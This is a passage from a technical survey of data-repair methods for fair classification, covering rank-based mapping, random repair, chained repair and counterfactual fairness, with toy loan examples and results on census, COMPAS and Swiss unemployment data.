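The combinatorial version sorts the groups' values at a given rank and moves a person's value part of the way along the list towards the median. If the incomes at that rank in five groups are 20, 30, 50, 60 and 90, a person with the 90 is in fifth place and the median is in third. A strength of one half moves her to fourth place, so she receives 60. The result is always a value that some group has, which suits features such as the number of children, where a fraction makes no sense.

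But this version can reverse the order of people within a group. In the following example, two people in group A have incomes of 50 and 60. Each row shows the income in every group at the rank of one of these two people.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower rank | 50 | 49 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Higher rank | 60 | 70 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

Half repair moves the person with 50, who has the highest income in her row, from fifth place to fourth, so she receives 49. It moves the person with 60 from fourth place to 3.5, which the method rounds down to third, so he receives 11. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that such reversals can occur. They conjecture, but do not prove, that stronger repair makes the groups harder to tell apart.

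The geometric version moves each value in a straight line towards its fully repaired value:

(1 − λ)a + λa′.

At a strength of one half, the toy incomes become 25, 37.5 and 50 in group 0 and 35, 52.5 and 70 in group 1. The order within each group stays the same, and the earth mover's distance between the groups halves from 30 to 15.

### Closer together but still separate

Shrinking the distance between two groups does not necessarily make them harder to tell apart. Suppose everyone in group 0 has the value 0 and everyone in group 1 has the value 1. Repair at strength 0.5 moves these values to 0.25 and 0.75, and repair at strength 0.99 moves them to 0.495 and 0.505. In either case, a flexible classifier can easily identify everyone's group by placing a cut-off between the two values. The group information is removed only at full repair, when both groups have the same value.

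The same thing happens with values that are spread out. In an example from del Barrio and colleagues, each group's values are spread evenly over an interval of length 1. If the intervals run from −3 to −2 and from 2 to 3, the groups do not overlap until the strength exceeds 0.8.

The relevant measure here is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of values. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. As del Barrio and colleagues prove, it determines how well anyone can guess group membership:

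lowest balanced error rate = ½(1 − total variation distance).

In the example with intervals, the distance is still 1 at a strength of 0.8, so guesses can be perfect. At 0.9, the distance is 0.5, and the best guess has a balanced error rate of 0.25.

### Random repair

*Obtaining Fairness using Optimal Transport Theory* (Gordaliza, Del Barrio and colleagues, 2019), the published version of the same work, proposes random repair as an alternative to moving everyone part of the way. It makes a random draw for each person, replacing the original value with the fully repaired one with probability λ and otherwise leaving it unchanged.

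At a strength of one half, about half of each group in the 0-and-1 example receives the repaired value 0.5, and the rest keep 0 or 1. Nobody can tell which group a person with 0.5 belongs to. At strength λ, the total variation distance between the groups' repaired distributions is at most 1 − λ, so no method of guessing the group can have a balanced error rate below λ/2. In this example the minimum is 0.25, whereas geometric repair at the same strength allows perfect guesses.

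The guarantee holds for the group as a whole, not for each member, because people whose values stay the same remain as identifiable as before. Random repair also does not always preserve the order within groups. In the toy example, if the draw changes one applicant's income from 30 to 45 and leaves another's at 40, the lower earner now ranks above the higher one. Two applicants from the same group with the same income can also receive different values by chance, which a lender might find hard to defend.

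Del Barrio and colleagues compared the two kinds of partial repair on US census data, with sex as S. They looked for the repair strength at which the confidence interval for the ratio of favourable prediction rates reached 0.8. For logistic regression, random repair needed a strength of 0.3 and geometric repair 0.55, with error rates of 20.7 and 21.4 per cent. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, both needed 0.5, but random repair had the lower error rate (19.3 against 20.8 per cent). However, the researchers repaired only the test data, so the results are weak evidence of how a classifier trained on repaired data would perform.

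### Estimating ranks from limited data

So far the toy groups have been the same size, so every rank in one group has an exact partner in the other. When the groups differ in size, some ranks have no exact partner, and the mapped incomes can differ between groups. If group 0 has incomes of 20 and 40 and group 1 has 40, 60 and 80, Chen and colleagues' formula gives 44 and 64 in group 0 but 32, 52 and 64 in group 1. The discrepancy shrinks as the groups grow.

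Del Barrio and colleagues remove it by splitting people into weighted copies. In this example, the applicant who earns 20 becomes two records, one of 32 with two-thirds of her weight and one of 44 with the remaining third. The middle applicant in group 1 is split equally between 44 and 52. Both groups then have the same four values with the same total weights. The drawback is that a classifier may approve one copy of an applicant and refuse the other.

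Feldman and colleagues use a coarser method. They divide every group into the same number of quantile buckets, based on the size of the smallest group, and represent each bucket by its median. If one group has 3 members and another has 300, there are three buckets, and the 100 people in each of the larger group's buckets receive the same value, which can erase most of the detail in that group's data.

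Software packages limit the number of buckets differently. MathWorks' MATLAB function *disparateImpactRemover* uses 100 quantiles or the size of the smallest group, whichever is lower. A sample of 53 women and 47 men would therefore get 47 quantiles. In the R package fairmodels, *Disparate impact remover* uses at most 101 buckets, and no more than the number of distinct values in the group with the fewest. It replaces each value with its bucket's value, so the data usually change slightly even at a strength of zero. The MathWorks formula keeps the original value in the blend, so a strength of zero leaves the data unchanged.

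Outliers are a problem in small groups because one person can account for a large share of the ranks. If the top earner in group 1 made 800 instead of 80, the weighted mean would raise the top processed income from 60 to 420 in both groups. The median version is no safer with two groups, but with three or more it would ignore a single extreme value. Features with many tied values are a separate problem because people with the same value share a rank.

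Even with plenty of data, full repair may not equalise predictions. An example in the MathWorks documentation repairs five features of US census data, such as age and weekly working hours, by race. The rate of favourable predictions for American Indian and Eskimo people rose from 42 to 93 per cent of the rate for white people, but for Black people it rose only from 61 to 67 per cent. Overall accuracy fell from 80.2 to 79.6 per cent. The remaining gap may come from combinations of features, which the mapping does not equalise, or from tied values, since most people in these data have no capital gains or losses.

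### New applicants

A bank has to process new applicants in the same way as its training data. With Chen and colleagues' formula, the mapping learned from the toy data rises in steps. A new applicant in group 0 who earns 39 has a rank of 2/3 and receives 45, the same as someone who earns 30. At 40 the processed income jumps to 60 and stays there for any higher income, even 400. An applicant who earns 19 has a rank of 0. That rank has no lowest corresponding value, so the formula returns minus infinity. A practical version therefore needs an extra rule, such as using the lowest training value.

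Interpolation smooths out the steps. In group 0, incomes of 30 and 40 map to 45 and 60, so an income of 35 could map to 52.5. This is harder when a method moves several features together, because people no longer have a single order. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo, 2025) extends such a mapping to new points while preserving cyclical monotonicity, which means that no reshuffling of people among their destinations would reduce the total squared distance moved. For a single feature, this means keeping people in order. With this method, a lender does not have to recalculate the whole mapping for each new applicant, but the method assumes that the groups' distributions have not changed since training.

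Some software does not carry the mapping over to new data. In Holistic AI's source code for the Feldman repair, the fitting step stores nothing, and the program repairs each new batch using the ranks within that batch. An applicant who earns 30 would rank highest in her group if the others in the batch earn 10 and 20, but lowest if they earn 50 and 60. The classifier could therefore approve her in one batch and refuse her in the other.

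### Categories without an order

Marginal distribution mapping uses ranks, so it only works on values that have an order. Feldman and colleagues convert ordered categories, such as levels of education, into whole numbers, but they drop unordered ones, such as occupation, before the repair. This loses any information those columns hold about the outcome. Keeping them unrepaired would leave possible proxies in the data, so MathWorks suggests training only on continuous and ordered features after a repair. Orthogonalisation can process an unordered category as a set of yes-or-no columns, although the resulting values may reveal the group.

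### Several sensitive attributes

Repairing data for race and sex together requires ranking people within each combination, such as Black women or white men. Feldman and colleagues did this on US census data with two categories per attribute, giving four groups, and lost little more accuracy than when they repaired for one attribute. They explain this partly by the size of the dataset, which has nearly 49,000 people. Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, and every group needs enough members for reliable ranks.

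Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware data Repair using Optimal Transport*, call the resulting shortage of data "dilution". Dilution can also occur with a single attribute if one group is rare. Their version further divides people by an unprotected attribute, such as education, because it aims to remove only the differences between people who are alike in that respect. They propose collecting data on each subgroup until another observation barely changes its estimated distribution. A lender that has only a fixed set of past applications cannot do this.

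*Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) describes a related approach that learns the repair from a small research dataset and applies it to a larger archive. This reduces the data needed for learning, but Langbridge and colleagues warn that such repairs work less well for groups with few members in the research data.

Software can also limit the choice of groups. The fairness toolkit AIF360 accepts only one sensitive attribute for its version of the Feldman repair. Lale, a Python library with its own interface to AIF360's methods, accepts several and defines the combined reference group as people who belong to the reference group on every attribute. For example, if the reference groups are white people and men, the combined group is white men. If the program then treats everyone else as one group, it ranks white women, Black women and Black men together, and the differences among these three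 groups remain.

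## Uncorrelated, equally distributed, independent: three meanings of "removed"

Orthogonalisation and marginal distribution mapping both process one feature at a time, but a classifier uses the features together. A claim that a method has "removed" group membership can therefore mean any of the three things in the table, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Condition | What is the same in every group | Which method achieves it | What it guarantees |
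|---|---|---|---|
| Equal averages | The average of each feature | Orthogonalisation | Any linear score has the same average in every group |
| Equal distributions | The whole distribution of each feature | Marginal distribution mapping | Any classifier that uses a single feature meets demographic parity |
| Joint independence | The distribution of all the features together | Neither, in general | Every classifier that uses only the processed features meets demographic parity |

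If the features are jointly independent of S, each feature has the same distribution for every value of S, because summing the joint distribution over the other features gives the distribution of each one. Features with equal distributions also have equal averages, because an average depends only on the distribution. Mapped features are therefore uncorrelated with S.

The weaker conditions do not imply the stronger ones. For example, the orthogonalised incomes in the toy bank (35, 45, 55 in group 0 and 25, 45, 65 in group 1) have equal averages but different distributions. With one feature, equal distributions and joint independence are the same condition, so an example with equal distributions but no joint independence needs at least two features. The weaker methods do achieve joint independence under some causal assumptions about how S affects the features.

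### Two features that match or differ

Suppose that a bank records two yes-or-no features, coded as 0 and 1. Within each group, the two pairs shown are equally common.

| | Half of the group | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Group 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Each feature averages ½ in both groups, so orthogonalisation subtracts ½ and adds it back. Each feature also has the same distribution in both groups, so the mapping returns 0 for 0 and 1 for 1. Neither method changes any values, so checking whether the two features match still reveals an applicant's group with certainty.

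Suppose the bank's officers approved all of group 1 and nobody in group 0. A decision tree can reproduce this policy by splitting on one feature and then on the other. The usual tree-growing algorithm may miss it, because it judges each split by how much that split alone improves the fit, and splitting on either feature alone leaves half the applicants on each side approved. In real data, small chance differences usually produce a first split, and the second then separates the groups. Neural networks with a hidden layer can also learn the pattern, as can nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the decisions made in the most similar past cases.

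Logistic regression on the two features cannot learn it. Neither feature alone is related to approval, so the model gives everyone a 50 per cent probability. But if an analyst adds the product of the features as a third column, the model can compute a₁ + a₂ − 2a₁a₂, which is 0 for everyone in group 0 and 1 for everyone in group 1.

This does not make linear classifiers safe. Suppose instead that the officers ignored S and approved everyone with a 1 on both features. A linear classifier can match their decisions by approving applicants whose features add up to more than 1.5. It approves half of group 0 and nobody in group 1. The sum is 0 or 2 in group 0 and always 1 in group 1. Its average is the same in both groups but its spread differs, even though each feature has the same spread in both.

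### How predictability limits unfairness

The harder it is to guess S from the features, the less a classifier that uses only those features can favour a group. Feldman and colleagues formalise this by treating a classifier's decisions as guesses about group membership.

Suppose a classifier approves a share p₀ of group 0 and a share p₁ of group 1. Read each approval as the guess "group 1" and each refusal as the guess "group 0". The guesses are wrong for a share p₀ of group 0 and a share 1 − p₁ of group 1, so their balanced error rate is

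(1 + p₀ − p₁)/2.

Let B be the lowest balanced error rate that any method of guessing can achieve from the same features. The expression above cannot be less than B, which gives

p₁ − p₀ ≤ 1 − 2B.

Treating each approval as a guess of "group 0" instead gives the same limit for p₀ − p₁. For example, if the best possible guess has a balanced error rate of 0.4, the groups' approval rates can differ by at most 20 percentage points. A lender could reach this limit by approving exactly the people whom the best method assigns to group 1. By the formula of del Barrio and colleagues, 1 − 2B equals the total variation distance between the groups' joint distributions.

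In the matching-pairs example, B is 0.5 for either feature alone, so a classifier that uses only one feature cannot produce a gap. For both features together, B is 0, and the gap can reach 100 points.

*Optimal Pre-Processing to Achieve Fairness and Its Relationship with Total Variation Barycenter* (2021) chooses the repair that changes the data least while keeping the total variation distance between the groups below a chosen limit. The size of the change, also measured by total variation, limits how much a model's performance can change. Total variation depends on how much of the data changes rather than how far the values move, so the repair tends to leave some records alone and change others completely, much as random repair does.

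To use the bound, an auditor has to know B, the lowest balanced error rate that any method can achieve. The error rate of any particular model is only an upper estimate of B. If the auditor's model has a balanced error rate of 0.45, the gap might appear to be at most 10 points, but if a better model has a rate of 0.35, a gap of 30 points is possible. On the matching pairs, an auditor using logistic regression would find a rate of 0.5 and wrongly conclude that the data are safe.

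#### The 80 per cent rule

Feldman and colleagues also connect predictability to the rule that one group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the other's. Let β be the share of group 0 that a classifier approves. If this is at most 80 per cent of group 1's rate, then group 1's rate is at least 1.25β and the gap is at least β/4. Read as guesses, the decisions then have a balanced error rate of at most

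½ − β/8.

So if B is above this threshold, no classifier that approves at least a share β of group 0 can break the rule by disadvantaging that group.

Suppose B is 0.46, which limits the gap between the groups' selection rates to 8 percentage points. A lender that approves 40 per cent of group 0 can approve at most 48 per cent of group 1, a ratio of 0.83. B is above the threshold of 0.45, so the data pass. An employer that hires 10 per cent of group 0 could hire 18 per cent of group 1 using the same features, a ratio of 0.56. B is now below the threshold, which has risen to 0.4875, so the data fail. The less often a classifier selects people, the less predictable S has to be to rule out a violation.

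The theorem also states the converse, that a violation is possible if the data are predictable. The converse holds only if β is the selection rate of the classifier built from the guesses, not a rate fixed in advance. Del Barrio and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by stating the result for one classifier at a time.

Feldman and colleagues also state a theorem that full repair makes S unpredictable, but their proof covers only a single feature. When there are several features, they repair each one separately, which leaves S perfectly predictable in the matching-pairs example.

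### Repairing each feature given the ones before it

Johndrow and Lum (2019), in *An Algorithm for Removing Sensitive Information*, extend the repair so that it achieves joint independence. They put the features in order and process them one after another, ranking each person among people of the same group who also have the same values on the features already processed:

w₁ = G₁⁻¹(F(a₁ | S))

w₂ = G₂⁻¹(F(a₂ | S, w₁))

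w₃ = G₃⁻¹(F(a₃ | S, w₁, w₂)),

and so on. Here F gives the person's rank among those comparable people, and Gⱼ is the target distribution for feature j.

Suppose the bank processes income first and savings second, and an applicant's savings are higher than those of 70 per cent of the people in her group with the same processed income. The bank then sets her processed savings to the 70th percentile of savings among all applicants.

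Johndrow and Lum suggest using each feature's original distribution across everyone as the target. In the toy bank, this would turn each group's incomes into 30, 40 and 80, while averaging the groups' values at each rank gives 30, 45 and 60. They consider the choice of target less important than the ranking, partly because analysts often transform features again before fitting a model.

The proof of joint independence is short. At each step, the processed value has the distribution Gⱼ whatever the person's group and earlier processed values. The probability of a whole set of processed values is therefore

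p(w₁, w₂, … | S) = p(w₁) p(w₂) …,

and S does not appear on the right-hand side.

The formula shows that the processed features are independent of one another as well as of S, which joint independence from S does not require. Income and savings normally rise together, but after this repair they are unrelated. Processed savings measure how much someone has saved compared with similar people, rather than how much money they have. Johndrow and Lum acknowledge that some analysts may prefer to repair each feature separately because the results are easier to interpret. For example, a defendant's number of earlier arrests becomes a race-adjusted number.

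In the matching-pairs example, the chained repair leaves the first feature unchanged. Group and first feature together determine the second, so the second has no remaining variation to rank, and the method replaces it with the equivalent of a coin toss. This removes all information about S, but also any information the second feature carried about the outcome. If the bank processed the features in the opposite order, the guarantee would be the same, but the first feature would be replaced and the information in the second would survive.

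Del Barrio and colleagues reach joint independence for two groups by moving all the features at once. They pair people across the groups to minimise the total squared distance between partners, then move both partners to a point between them. In this example, they could pair (0, 0) with (0, 1) and (1, 1) with (1, 0). The midpoints are (0, ½) and (1, ½), so the first feature is unchanged and the second becomes a constant. The result is as independent of S as the chained repair's, but needs no random noise. However, finding the best pairing becomes harder as the number of people grows, and with many features even the closest partners may be far apart.

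### Random draws for discrete features

Rank-based repair can fail on features that take only a few values. Johndrow and Lum point out in an earlier version of their paper, *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017), that when a feature is binary, such a repair gives all the ones in a group the same new value, and likewise all the zeros. It therefore cannot make the feature independent of S if the groups have different shares of ones.

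Suppose again that 40 per cent of group 0 and 80 per cent of an equally large group 1 own a home. Under the formula that averages the groups' values at each rank, owners in both groups keep the value 1, but non-owners receive 0.5 in group 0 and 0 in group 1. The processed feature therefore identifies the group of every non-owner. When many people share a value, the mapping fails even to make the distributions equal.

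Johndrow and Lum solve this by spreading tied people at random over the ranks they share. Non-owners make up the bottom 60 per cent of group 0, so each gets a random rank between 0 and 0.6. Overall, 40 per cent of applicants do not own a home, so ranks up to 0.4 become 0 and higher ranks become 1.

| | Non-owners | Owners | Processed share of owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | One-third become owners | Unchanged | 60% |
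| Group 1 | Unchanged | One-quarter become non-owners | 60% |

Both groups now have the same share of recorded owners, and most people keep their original value. But the data contain false records, which are assigned at random. To limit the effect on any individual, Johndrow and Lum create 50 versions of the data with different random draws and average the predictions.

### Predicting re-arrest in Florida

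Johndrow and Lum tested the chained repair on the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, with race as S and re-arrest within two years as Y. They used six features: age, sex, number of adult prior offences, and three counts of juvenile charges. They aimed for demographic parity because they consider re-arrest a biased measure of reoffending. In the research they cite, police arrest Black drug users at several times the rate of white users, although both groups use drugs at roughly the same rate.

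They processed age first, using its observed distribution within each racial group. They used regression models designed for data with many zeros for the four counts, and processed sex last, using logistic regression. They then trained a random forest on the processed features and compared it with one trained on the original features, excluding race. The table gives results before and after the repair, with a predicted probability above 0.5 counted as high risk.

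| Group | Labelled high risk (%) | Accuracy (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 47 → 40 | 67 → 66 | 28 → 23 |
| White | 25 → 39 | 69 → 65 | 14 → 28 |
| Hispanic | 27 → 42 | 72 → 70 | 15 → 28 |

The largest gap in high-risk labels shrank from 22 points to 3. The AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.71, which is comparable to the 0.70 that the makers of COMPAS, a commercial risk score, reported for their score on these data.

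The AUC changed little, but the results for individual groups changed more. Accuracy for white defendants fell by 4 points, and their false positive rate doubled. The false positive rates of the three groups became more alike, but a high-risk label became less informative for white defendants. Among white defendants with that label, the share who were re-arrested fell from 64 to 54 per cent after the repair. Among African American defendants with the label, it rose from 71 to 73 per cent. Johndrow and Lum caution that all these figures compare predictions with re-arrest, the measure they distrust.

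The experiment does not show how much the chaining helped. Johndrow and Lum also repaired each feature separately and found a similar trade-off between true and false positives, but they compared the racial distributions of predictions only for the chained repair and the original data.

A simulation of 10,000 cases gives clearer evidence. Each case had one continuous and one yes-or-no feature, and the two features were related differently in the two groups. Ordinary linear regressions fitted after repairing each feature separately still produced visibly different distributions of predictions for the two groups. After the chained repair, the distributions were almost identical. As in the matching-pairs example, the distribution of even a linear score depends on how the features combine, so it can differ between groups.

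### What the chained repair costs

The guarantee requires the correct distribution of each feature given S and all the features processed before it. Even with two groups and ten yes-or-no features, the last step involves 2 × 2⁹ = 1,024 combinations of group and earlier features. That is usually too many to rank people directly within each combination.

Regression models need less data because they assume a pattern across combinations. They also let the method handle small groups and continuous sensitive attributes, such as parental income. But if the assumed pattern is wrong, for example because the model omits an interaction, some information about S can remain no matter how much data the analyst collects. Johndrow and Lum therefore recommend building and checking each model by hand instead of automating the procedure. They expect this to be practical because most applications have few features.

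Checking the result is also difficult. Johndrow and Lum measured the association between every pair of columns in the processed data, including race, and found that most had fallen to nearly zero. They acknowledge that this check covers only two-way relationships. It would miss the matching pairs, because neither feature is associated with S and the two features are not associated with each other across both groups combined. The nearly identical distributions of the random forest's predictions are stronger evidence, because a forest can use combinations of features.

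They envisage splitting the work between two organisations. One holds the data on race and performs the repair, and the other builds the model from the processed features without seeing anyone's race. The first organisation also has to process new defendants' data and retest the data regularly, since the relationships between features may change.

### Assigning unemployed people to training

Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, treat joint independence as the ideal but do not try to achieve it. They consider the distributions needed for the chained repair too hard to estimate without strong assumptions, especially when earlier features are continuous. They therefore map each feature separately, breaking ties at random as Johndrow and Lum do, and test whether the resulting decisions still depend on S.

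Bearth and colleagues use data on 64,262 people registered as unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003. The task is to assign each person to one of five types of programme, such as a vocational or computer course, or to none. Sex and nationality (Swiss or foreign) define four sensitive groups. The assignment rule may use age, past earnings and whether the person has a degree. They use policy trees, which are decision trees that maximise an expected benefit instead of reproducing past decisions. The benefit here is the number of months in work during the 31 months after a programme starts.

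They use Cramér's V to measure how strongly assignments depend on group. It runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The results below are for people whose data was not used to build the trees.

| Assignment rule | Cramér's V | Expected months in work |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with S included | 0.459 | 17.909 |
| Tree with S deleted | 0.266 | 17.882 |
| Tree with mapped features | 0.089 | 17.883 |
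| Computer course for everyone | 0 | 17.873 |

Mapping the features reduced the association by two-thirds compared with deleting S, without lowering expected employment. But even sending everyone on a computer course lowers it by only 0.036 months, or about a day, compared with the best tree in the table. A more complex rule, which gives each person the programme with the highest estimated benefit, achieves 18.174 months. The trees are therefore a weak test of how much fairness would worsen outcomes where decisions matter more.

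The remaining association of 0.089 is small but statistically significant. It presumably comes mostly from combinations of age, earnings and education, since each mapped feature has nearly the same distribution in every group. But when Bearth and colleagues counted employment only in the second year after the programme started, or only in the last 12 months of the data, the association fell to nearly zero and they could no longer reject independence. With these outcomes, including S produced fairer assignments than deleting it, because the other features acted as proxies for S.

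A tree built on mapped features is hard to read because its cut-offs refer to processed values. Bearth and colleagues translate each cut-off back into original units, which gives a separate tree for each of the four groups. The age limits are similar across groups, but the earnings limits differ substantially, most of all between Swiss men and foreign women. Where many people have exactly the cut-off value, the translated tree randomly assigns a fixed share of them to each side. Their preferred version also maps the estimated benefits of each programme. Compared with the tree that only deletes S, it lowers expected employment for about 5 per cent of people and raises it for another 5 per cent.

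## When processed features make predictions counterfactually fair

Joint independence is about groups, while counterfactual fairness is about what would have happened to an individual in another group. Any proof that a method achieves counterfactual fairness has to start from a causal model, which is a set of equations for how group membership and other causes produce the data.

### The causal model

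Chen and colleagues use three equations:

S = k(W)

A = f(S, U)

Y = q(S, A, V).

W, U and V are causes that the data do not record. U, for example, covers everything besides group membership that affects income, such as talent or luck. The model assumes that the three are independent of one another, so U has the same distribution in every group.

To work out what a person's features would have been in another group, we infer U from her actual group and features, change S, and recompute A with the same U. Suppose income in the toy bank is 30 + 10U in group 0 and 60 + 20U in group 1, where U is −1, 0 or 1. An applicant in group 0 who earns 40 must have U = 1, so she would have earned 80 in group 1.

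Let Ŷₜ be the prediction that a person would receive in group t. Predictions are counterfactually fair if, for all groups s and t and all features a,

P(Ŷₜ = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Ŷₛ = 1 | S = s, A = a).

Both sides describe the same people, those who actually belong to group s and have features a. The rule "approve above 40" fails because it refuses the applicant who earns 40 but would have approved her had she earned 80.

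Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva introduced this definition in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A classifier can satisfy it by using only information that S does not affect, but Chen and colleagues expect such predictions to be inaccurate because they leave out so much other information.

### The FLAP algorithm

Fair Learning through dAta Preprocessing (FLAP) keeps the affected features but processes them first. It has four steps:

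1. Process every past applicant's features by orthogonalisation or marginal distribution mapping.
2. Train a classifier on the processed features and the past decisions, without S.
3. Process each new applicant's features, using her group and the averages or distributions from the training data.
4. Approve her at random, with the probability that the classifier predicts.

Because of the random draw, two identical applicants can get different decisions, but their chances are equal. A lender could instead use a fixed cut-off without affecting the fairness guarantee, since the decision would still depend only on the processed features.

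In a variant of the second step, the classifier also receives S during training, and the algorithm averages the classifier's predictions over the groups. If officers approved all of group 1 and nobody in group 0, the classifier would learn probabilities of 1 and 0. Averaging over groups of equal size would give everyone a probability of 0.5.

### When orthogonalisation is enough

For orthogonalisation, Chen and colleagues assume that the effect of U on A is the same in every group. They call this the strong condition. Formally, the derivative of f with respect to U does not involve S, so income is the sum of a part that depends on the group and a part that depends on U:

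A = g(S) + h(U).

Moving to another group would then change everyone's income by the same amount. The average income in group s is g(s) plus the average of h(U), which is the same in every group because U is independent of S. Subtracting the group average therefore cancels g(s), and adding the overall average gives

a′ = h(U) − E[h(U)] + E(A).

Processed income depends only on U. Changing a person's group leaves U the same, so their processed income and the prediction also stay the same.

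The toy incomes break this condition because a one-unit rise in U adds 10 to income in group 0 and 20 in group 1. The applicant with U = 1 has a processed income of 55 in group 0 but would have had 65 in group 1. With a cut-off of 60, she would therefore be refused in group 0 and approved in group 1.

### When the mapping is enough

The mapping requires only the weak condition, that a higher U moves A in the same direction in every group, though the size of the effect can differ between groups.

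Take a single continuous feature, such as income, and a single hidden cause. If income rises with U in every group, a person earns more than exactly those members of her group who have a lower U. Their share is the same in every group, because U has the same distribution in each. She would therefore have the same rank in any group. The value at that rank in group t is f(t, U), which is what she would have earned there. So the mapping averages her incomes across the groups:

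a′ = Σₜ P(S = t) f(t, U).

Her own group does not appear on the right-hand side, so changing it would not change her processed income. If income falls as U rises in every group, the same argument works with the order reversed. In the toy bank, the applicant with U = 1 has a mapped income of 60 in either group.

As Chen and colleagues word it, the condition compares directions across groups at each value of U, so the direction could still change as U rises. The proof also needs income to rise throughout or fall throughout. For example, suppose income equals U in both groups when U is positive, but when U is negative it equals −U in group 0 and −2U in group 1. The direction agrees at every value other than zero, but people with U = −1 and U = 1 have equal incomes in group 0 and unequal incomes in group 1, so they cannot all keep the same rank in both groups.

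With several features, the argument works if each has one hidden cause and those causes are jointly independent of S. The processed features then depend only on the hidden causes, so they are also jointly independent of S. These assumptions fail for the matching pairs, where two features always match in group 0 and always differ in group 1. If one hidden cause produces both features, it moves them in the same direction in group 0 and in opposite directions in group 1. If each feature has its own cause, the two causes are related differently in the two groups, so they are not jointly independent of S.

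Both proofs use the true averages and distributions. A bank has to estimate them, so its predictions will be only approximately fair even if the causal model is right.

### Two cases from the paper

In Chen and colleagues' loan model, income is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve:

A = c₁ exp(c₂ + λₐS + c₃σˢU),

where c₁, c₃ and σ are positive and U has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Income rises with U in both groups, so the weak condition holds. The strong condition fails because U changes income by a percentage, which is a larger amount for people who earn more.

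The table uses parameter values from their simulations, with σ set to 2 and incomes rescaled to thousands. Group 1 makes up 70 per cent of applicants. Each row shows the same person in both groups.

| U | Income in group 0 | Income in group 1 | Orthogonalised, in group 0 | Orthogonalised, in group 1 | Mapped, in either group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 45 | 60 | 74 | 48 | 56 |
| 0 | 55 | 90 | 84 | 77 | 79 |
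| 1 | 67 | 134 | 96 | 122 | 114 |

After orthogonalisation, low earners would be better off in group 0 and high earners in group 1. Taking logarithms first would solve this problem if σ were 1, because group membership would then add a constant to everyone's log income. When σ is 2, the spread of log income also differs between the groups, so only marginal distribution mapping solves the problem.

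The other case is an admissions test scored from 0 to 100, taken by equal numbers of men and women. A woman's score is U, which is spread evenly from 0 to 100. A man's score is U plus a bonus of, say, 20 points, capped at 100. When U is above 80, increasing it raises a woman's score but not a man's, so neither condition holds.

The mapping still works below the cap. A woman with U = 50 scores 50 and would have scored 70 as a man, and both scores map to 60. But a woman with U = 90 scores 90, which maps to 95, while as a man she would have scored 100, which maps to 100. The mapped values differ because the mapping cannot rank the men who share the top score.

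Orthogonalisation is wrong for almost everyone, because the cap reduces the gap between the average scores from 20 to 18. The woman with U = 50 gets 59 but would have got 61 as a man, and the woman with U = 90 gets 99 but would have got 91 as a man. Shifting by averages can also imply impossible scores. Chen and colleagues note that if the average gap were 50 points, a woman with a score of 98 would have a counterfactual score of 148.

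### Would people keep their rank?

The proof for the mapping assumes that the top earner in one group would also be the top earner in another. Data on two groups show which incomes occur in each, but not what a person in one group would have earned in the other. In the toy bank, income in group 1 could be 60 − 20U instead of 60 + 20U. The data would be identical, but the top earner in group 0 would have been the lowest earner in group 1. Her mapped income would then be 60 in her own group and 30 in the other.

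Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, construct a similar pair of models for salaries at a start-up. Both models have the same arrows between causes and effects and produce the same data, but in one of them the hidden cause changes sign with the employee's group. Salaries are counterfactually fair under only one of the models.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that different causal models can fit the same data, but reply that one can redefine U as a person's rank within their group. Income then rises with U by definition, so the weak condition holds. This does not help when many people share a value, although Chen and colleagues say it works for purely discrete features. The redefinition also assumes, without showing, that a person with a given rank in their own group would have had the same rank in another.

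Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, calls a U defined in this way a mathematical construct that need not be a real cause. His counterexample gives each person two values, one for each group, with any correlation ρ between them. Suppose the values in both groups follow the same bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mapping then leaves every value unchanged. If ρ is 1, a person with a value of 1 in group 0 would also have had a value of 1 in group 1. If ρ is 0.5, her value in group 1 would have come from a bell curve with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. No amount of data can determine ρ, because we observe only one value for each person, even in an experiment that assigns people to groups at random.

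Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, does not conclude that people should abandon it. The 2017 paper had already called such assumptions conjectures, to be revised as knowledge improves. Silva recommends research on ranges of counterfactual values consistent with the data. Chen and colleagues move toward this with a second fairness measure, which compares each person with people in other groups whose ranks are within five percentage points of hers.

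Domain knowledge can make the assumption more or less plausible. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of patients who report their pain on a scale. If the hidden cause is the pain they actually feel, more pain should raise the reported score in every group, even if some groups under-report. The assumption is harder to defend when a hidden cause helps one group and harms another.

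### More than one hidden cause

Suppose that two hidden causes affect a feature:

A = U₁ + (1 + S)U₂.

Both causes raise A in both groups, so the weak condition holds for each. But a person with U₁ = 3 and U₂ = 0 has A = 3 in either group, while a person with U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 2 has A = 2 in group 0 and A = 4 in group 1, so their order reverses. The proof fails because "a higher U" no longer puts people in a single order. Combining the two causes into one number does not help, because the combination that determines A is U₁ + U₂ in group 0 and U₁ + 2U₂ in group 1.

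One of Chen and colleagues' simulations has this problem. Log income depends on one hidden cause that also affects schooling and on another that affects only income. The weight on the first is proportional to the group's average schooling, while the weight on the second is always 0.1, and these unequal weights break the ranking. The paper instead says that the conditions fail because years of schooling cannot go below zero. But in its equations schooling reaches zero at the same value of the hidden cause in every group with positive average schooling, so this limit does not break the weak condition.

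Johndrow and Lum's chained repair would work here, except for the few people at zero. It would rank incomes only among people with the same group and schooling. These people share the first hidden cause, so their ranking would depend only on the second.

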